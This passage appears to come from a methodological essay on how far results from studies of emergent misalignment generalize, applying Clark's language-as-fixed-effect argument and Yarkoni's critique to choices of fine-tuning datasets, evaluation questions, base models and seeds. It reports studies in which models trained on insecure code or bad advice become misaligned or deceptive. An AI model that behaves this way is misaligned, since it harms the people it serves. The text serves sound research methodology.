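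Clark (1973) called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. His remedy was to treat the words as a sample too. The experimenter calculates one F statistic across people (F₁) and another across words (F₂). F compares the variation due to the treatment with the variation due to chance, so larger values are stronger evidence. The experimenter then combines them:

min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂)

Min F′ is always smaller than either F₁ or F₂. For example, with 19 error degrees of freedom in each test, an F₁ of 8 gives p = 0.01 and an F₂ of 5 gives p = 0.04. Both are significant at the 0.05 level, but min F′ is 3.1, with a p-value of about 0.09.

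Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to see how much this matters. In extreme cases, the tests that ignored one source of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. But Clark's test was very conservative when words differed little or when people responded similarly to the treatment, so it could miss real effects.

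Raaijmakers and others later objected that experimenters rarely pick words at random. They often match the words in the two conditions for length and frequency, or rotate the same words through both, which removes most of the bias Clark worried about.

Both arguments apply to fine-tuning. When researchers train one model on bad medical advice and another on good answers to the same questions, the datasets are matched, so topic can't explain the result. When they compare medical data with insecure code, they have only one dataset of each kind, like a study that compares nouns with verbs using one of each. Matching also doesn't show whether the effect would be as large with another pair of datasets.

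### Yarkoni's extension and a reply

Yarkoni argued in *The generalizability crisis* that psychologists model differences between people as random but rarely do the same for other things they want to generalize over, such as stimuli, tasks and research sites. Their verbal conclusions are therefore much broader than the quantities they estimate. In a fine-tuning study, these other things would include the dataset, the questions, the base model, the judge and the learning rate.

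Taken literally, this would require sampling every design choice, which no study can do. One published reply, *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), objects to the aim itself, arguing that generality comes from a theory of what the different cases have in common, not from collecting observations in many settings. It adds that past observations are an especially poor guide in psychology because people behave differently once they know more.

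The reply is partly right. Twelve haphazardly chosen datasets don't show why an effect occurs or when it will fail. Base models also change, so a sample of models from one year may not represent the next year's. In the EMERGE benchmark, Domingues and colleagues found that the two newest of their eight models were the least susceptible, though the other six showed no consistent trend with release date. But researchers still need several datasets and models to test a theory of what the cases have in common, because the test must include cases that could contradict it.

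### A list of questions as a sample

The eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use show how much this choice matters. Schreiber and Goldstein report the difference in alignment score between their secure-code and insecure-code versions of GPT-4o for each one:

| Question | Difference (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| One wish | 32.1 |
| Ruler of the world | 29.9 |
| Three thoughts | 13.2 |
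| Gender roles | 10.4 |
| Quick buck | 8.9 |
| Dinner party | 3.9 |
| Feeling bored | 2.6 |
| Fed up with husband | 2.1 |

The average is 12.9 points. If the claim covers only these two models and these eight questions, only sampling error matters. With about 800 answers per model, the margin is roughly 1.5 points either way, which gives an interval of about 11 to 14.

If the claim is about questions in general, the data are the eight differences, one per question. Their standard deviation is 11.9 points, so the standard error of their average is 11.9/√8 = 4.2, and the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 23 points. Sampling more answers to the same eight questions would hardly narrow this interval.

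The same two models differed by 6.5 points on the 48 preregistered questions, which is well outside the narrow interval but inside the wide one. Even the wide interval may understate the uncertainty, because its calculation assumes the eight questions were a random sample, and the original researchers had picked them for interesting behaviour.

Questions also differ systematically. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models on 822 prompts from real chatbot users, chosen because a model could plausibly answer them harmfully. For each prompt, they measured how far the base model's internal activity was from its average activity on the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve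 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They report the layer of the network with the best correlation, which slightly overstates the relationship, but the pattern held across many layers.

A fixed list of questions can therefore resemble one training dataset much more closely than another. In EMERGE, models trained on insecure code averaged zero misaligned answers to the eight standard questions but scored 0.18 on the benchmark's measure of increased discrimination. Models trained on wrong mathematics also scored zero on the eight questions but 0.31 for deception. The eight questions and the full benchmark ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders. A study that compares datasets using only the eight questions may partly measure how similar each dataset is to those questions.

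### The dataset as a sample

Researchers can vary a dataset by drawing new examples from the same generator, using a different generator or format, choosing a different topic, or combining these changes. Changing the generator, format or topic can make a large difference.

Li and colleagues rewrote three datasets in another format while trying to keep the content the same. They turned bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences into code, and insecure code into advice. In the aesthetic dataset, for example, an answer about having "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos" became a function that returns the same sentence. The misalignment rate fell for every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

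If the harmless control is close to zero, changing the format can therefore remove about half of the treatment effect. A researcher who trained on only one format could not detect this, however many seeds they used.

It's less clear why the rate fell. Li and colleagues suggest that advice causes more misalignment because it resembles the evaluation questions. That explanation fits the two datasets they turned into code, but not the insecure code, which also caused less misalignment after they turned it into advice. The rewriting may have changed more than the format. In their example, the original assistant silently writes a flawed check on web addresses, while the rewritten one mentions the flaw and says it's fine. Selection could also explain the drop. Researchers knew these datasets because they had produced interesting behaviour, so we might expect almost any rewrite to weaken their effect.

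Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that answer length could change a conclusion. They repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, alternating between risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned even when retrained on risky advice. Misalignment therefore seemed easy to undo but hard to bring back.

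Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again. New seeds would probably have reproduced the original result, because every run would have used the same mismatched answers.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. Their experiments support this conclusion more strongly for realignment than for the original effect, which they reproduced. They used only one base model, so it is unclear how far the length effect extends to other models.

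The topic of the training data also matters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only two of twelve open models became misaligned with both seeds after training on insecure code, but all twelve became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. "Most open models resist emergent misalignment" would reasonably summarize the insecure-code result but not the medical-advice result. Some of the difference comes from the test, because several of its questions concern safety and harm, which bad medical advice directly involves.

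Findings about models' internals can depend on the dataset in the same way. In 2025, Soligo and others reported that models misaligned by different datasets shared a "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones. Li and colleagues examined three datasets from that line of work, on medicine, finance and sport, all of which consist of advice. For one model, they found a similarity of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Finding a shared direction across advice datasets therefore does not show that other kinds of dataset produce the same one.

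### Base models and the effect of size

For a claim about how models in general respond, the unit of replication is the base model. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned after training on insecure code, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the gap between arms (p = 0.012). The correlation uses one point for each of 13 models, and its 95% interval is about 0.19 to 0.89.

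Extra seeds would do little to narrow that interval. Variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points as estimated earlier from their paired seeds, accounts for only about a tenth of the variance among the 13 models' average gaps. The rest comes from differences between models, and only more models can average those out.

The 13 models are not fully independent either. DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-8B each appear in two versions, one with instruction training and one without, which presumably share their pretraining. The correlation calculated from the published gaps, with size on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.75, somewhat higher than the reported value. Merging each pair into one point lowers it only to about 0.74.

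The range of sizes matters more. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation by the same calculation is 0.34, which can't be distinguished from zero in a sample that small. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the relationship depends on including models above 200 billion parameters, and that it could reflect differences between model families instead. Only four models are that large: two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, a Qwen model, and GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate.

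The correlation was even stronger, 0.90, after training on medical advice, which is useful evidence that the pattern isn't specific to code. But this result comes from twelve of the same models, so if DeepSeek's models are unusually susceptible for some reason other than size, both correlations would be misleading in the same way.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and susceptibility in EMERGE. Their eight published scores have a correlation of about −0.15 with size on a logarithmic scale (95% interval −0.77 to 0.62). The difference between the two studies' correlations could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). EMERGE has no model above 70 billion parameters, so its results can't show whether very large models are more susceptible.

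A better test would compare several sizes within each of several families, to separate the effect of size from that of the developer's other choices. Even then, a dozen families would be a small sample.

### Pretraining seeds

Two base models can also differ by chance, because pretraining has a random seed too. Repeating it with a different seed would produce a different model of the same design. When researchers compare a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one, they have only one pretraining run of each.

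The 25 MultiBERTs described earlier, which differ only in their pretraining seed, make it possible to measure this. The release includes 125 fine-tuned models for each task, five from each pretrained one. Knopov and Shvai used them to work out how much of the variation in accuracy came from each stage:

| Task | Share of variance due to the pretraining seed | What five fine-tunes of one pretrained model are worth |
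|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 38% | 2.0 full runs |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 38% | 2.0 full runs |
| A smaller version of that task (RTE) | 13% | 3.3 full runs |

The last column uses the effective sample size formula from earlier. A full run means pretraining and fine-tuning with new seeds. With a share of 38%, even an unlimited number of fine-tunes of one pretrained model would be equivalent to only 2.6 full runs.

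On all three tasks, the fine-tuning seed mattered more than the pretraining seed. The standard deviation in accuracy between runs was about 0.5 points for sentiment and 0.2 for MNLI, but 6 points for RTE. These accuracies are for ordinary test items, and the BERT experiments described earlier found much larger differences between runs on unfamiliar sentences. The relative importance of the two seeds could also be quite different for misalignment in a modern language model.

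As Knopov and Shvai point out, a comparison that reuses one pretrained model estimates a narrower quantity than one that repeats every random stage. The narrower quantity is often the right one. For example, a developer who plans to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B has no use for the average over models that Meta might have trained. The pretraining seed becomes a problem when a claim attributes the difference between two models to a cause such as size or architecture.

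### Many settings or many seeds

A researcher with a fixed number of runs has to decide how to spread them across settings, where a setting is one combination of dataset and base model. Suppose the true effect of harmful data has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between settings and 5 between runs of the same setting. Also assume that each run has its own control and enough samples to make sampling error negligible.

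If S settings have R runs each, the variance of the overall mean is

10²/S + 5²/(SR)

With 12 runs, SR is always 12, so the second term is the same for every design. Only the number of settings changes the result:

| Design | Standard error of the overall mean (points) | 95% margin for the overall mean | Standard error for one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 settings, 1 run each | 3.2 | ±7.1 | 5.0 |
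| 6 settings, 2 runs each | 4.3 | ±11.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 settings, 3 runs each | 5.2 | ±16.5 | 2.9 |
| 1 setting, 12 runs | 10.1 | Can't be estimated | 1.4 |

The margins widen faster than the standard errors because fewer settings leave fewer degrees of freedom. The last design is the most misleading. Its 12 runs agree closely, so the researcher would report a margin of about 3 points. That margin is correct for the one setting studied, but the result is typically off by 10 points as an estimate of the average across settings.

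Testing more settings also helps support claims that an effect is common. If all 12 settings show the effect and are a fair sample, the rule for zero failures implies that probably at least 78% of such settings would show it in a single run. Twelve successes in one setting support the same conclusion about further runs of that recipe, but are almost no evidence about other settings.

However, one run per setting is a poor way to learn about any particular setting. Suppose one of the 12 results is 20 points above the average. If the standard deviation is 10 points between settings and 5 between runs of the same setting, the best estimate of that setting's true effect is 16 points above average. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the best estimate is only 4 points above average. In both cases, the 12 results would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the data can't show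 which estimate is right.

Rankings have the same weakness. If all 12 settings had the same true effect and runs varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest and lowest results would still typically be about 16 points apart. EMERGE has one run per setting, so its grid could make chance differences between datasets look real.

A few repeated runs would largely fix this. The researcher could use eight settings and train a second run in four of them. The standard error of the overall mean would rise only from 3.2 to 3.9 points, and the four pairs would give a rough estimate of how much runs vary. It would be best to choose the four at random or in advance. Repeating only the most surprising results is a good way to check them, but it gives a biased estimate of the usual variation.

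Running more seeds can be a better use of a budget than adding settings, because a new setting may require a new dataset that someone has to generate and check. If setting one up costs c and each run costs s, the best number of runs per setting is √((c/s) × 5²/10²), by the same reasoning as for samples and runs. That comes to one run when a setting costs four times as much as a run, and two when it costs 16 times as much. With public datasets and models, a new setting costs little more than another run, so by this formula it is better to add settings.

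The calculation assumes that the settings are a random sample of those the claim covers. In practice, researchers use datasets that are available, often because an earlier team got a striking result with them and then published them. Twelve such datasets may overstate how common the effect is, and the standard error won't reflect this bias. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing settings before seeing any results and by including some where their explanation predicts no effect.

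Running many seeds of one setting is still the better choice when the claim is about that setting. For example, a company may sell only one fine-tuning recipe, or a researcher may need to check whether one dataset's unexpected result replicates before trying to explain it.
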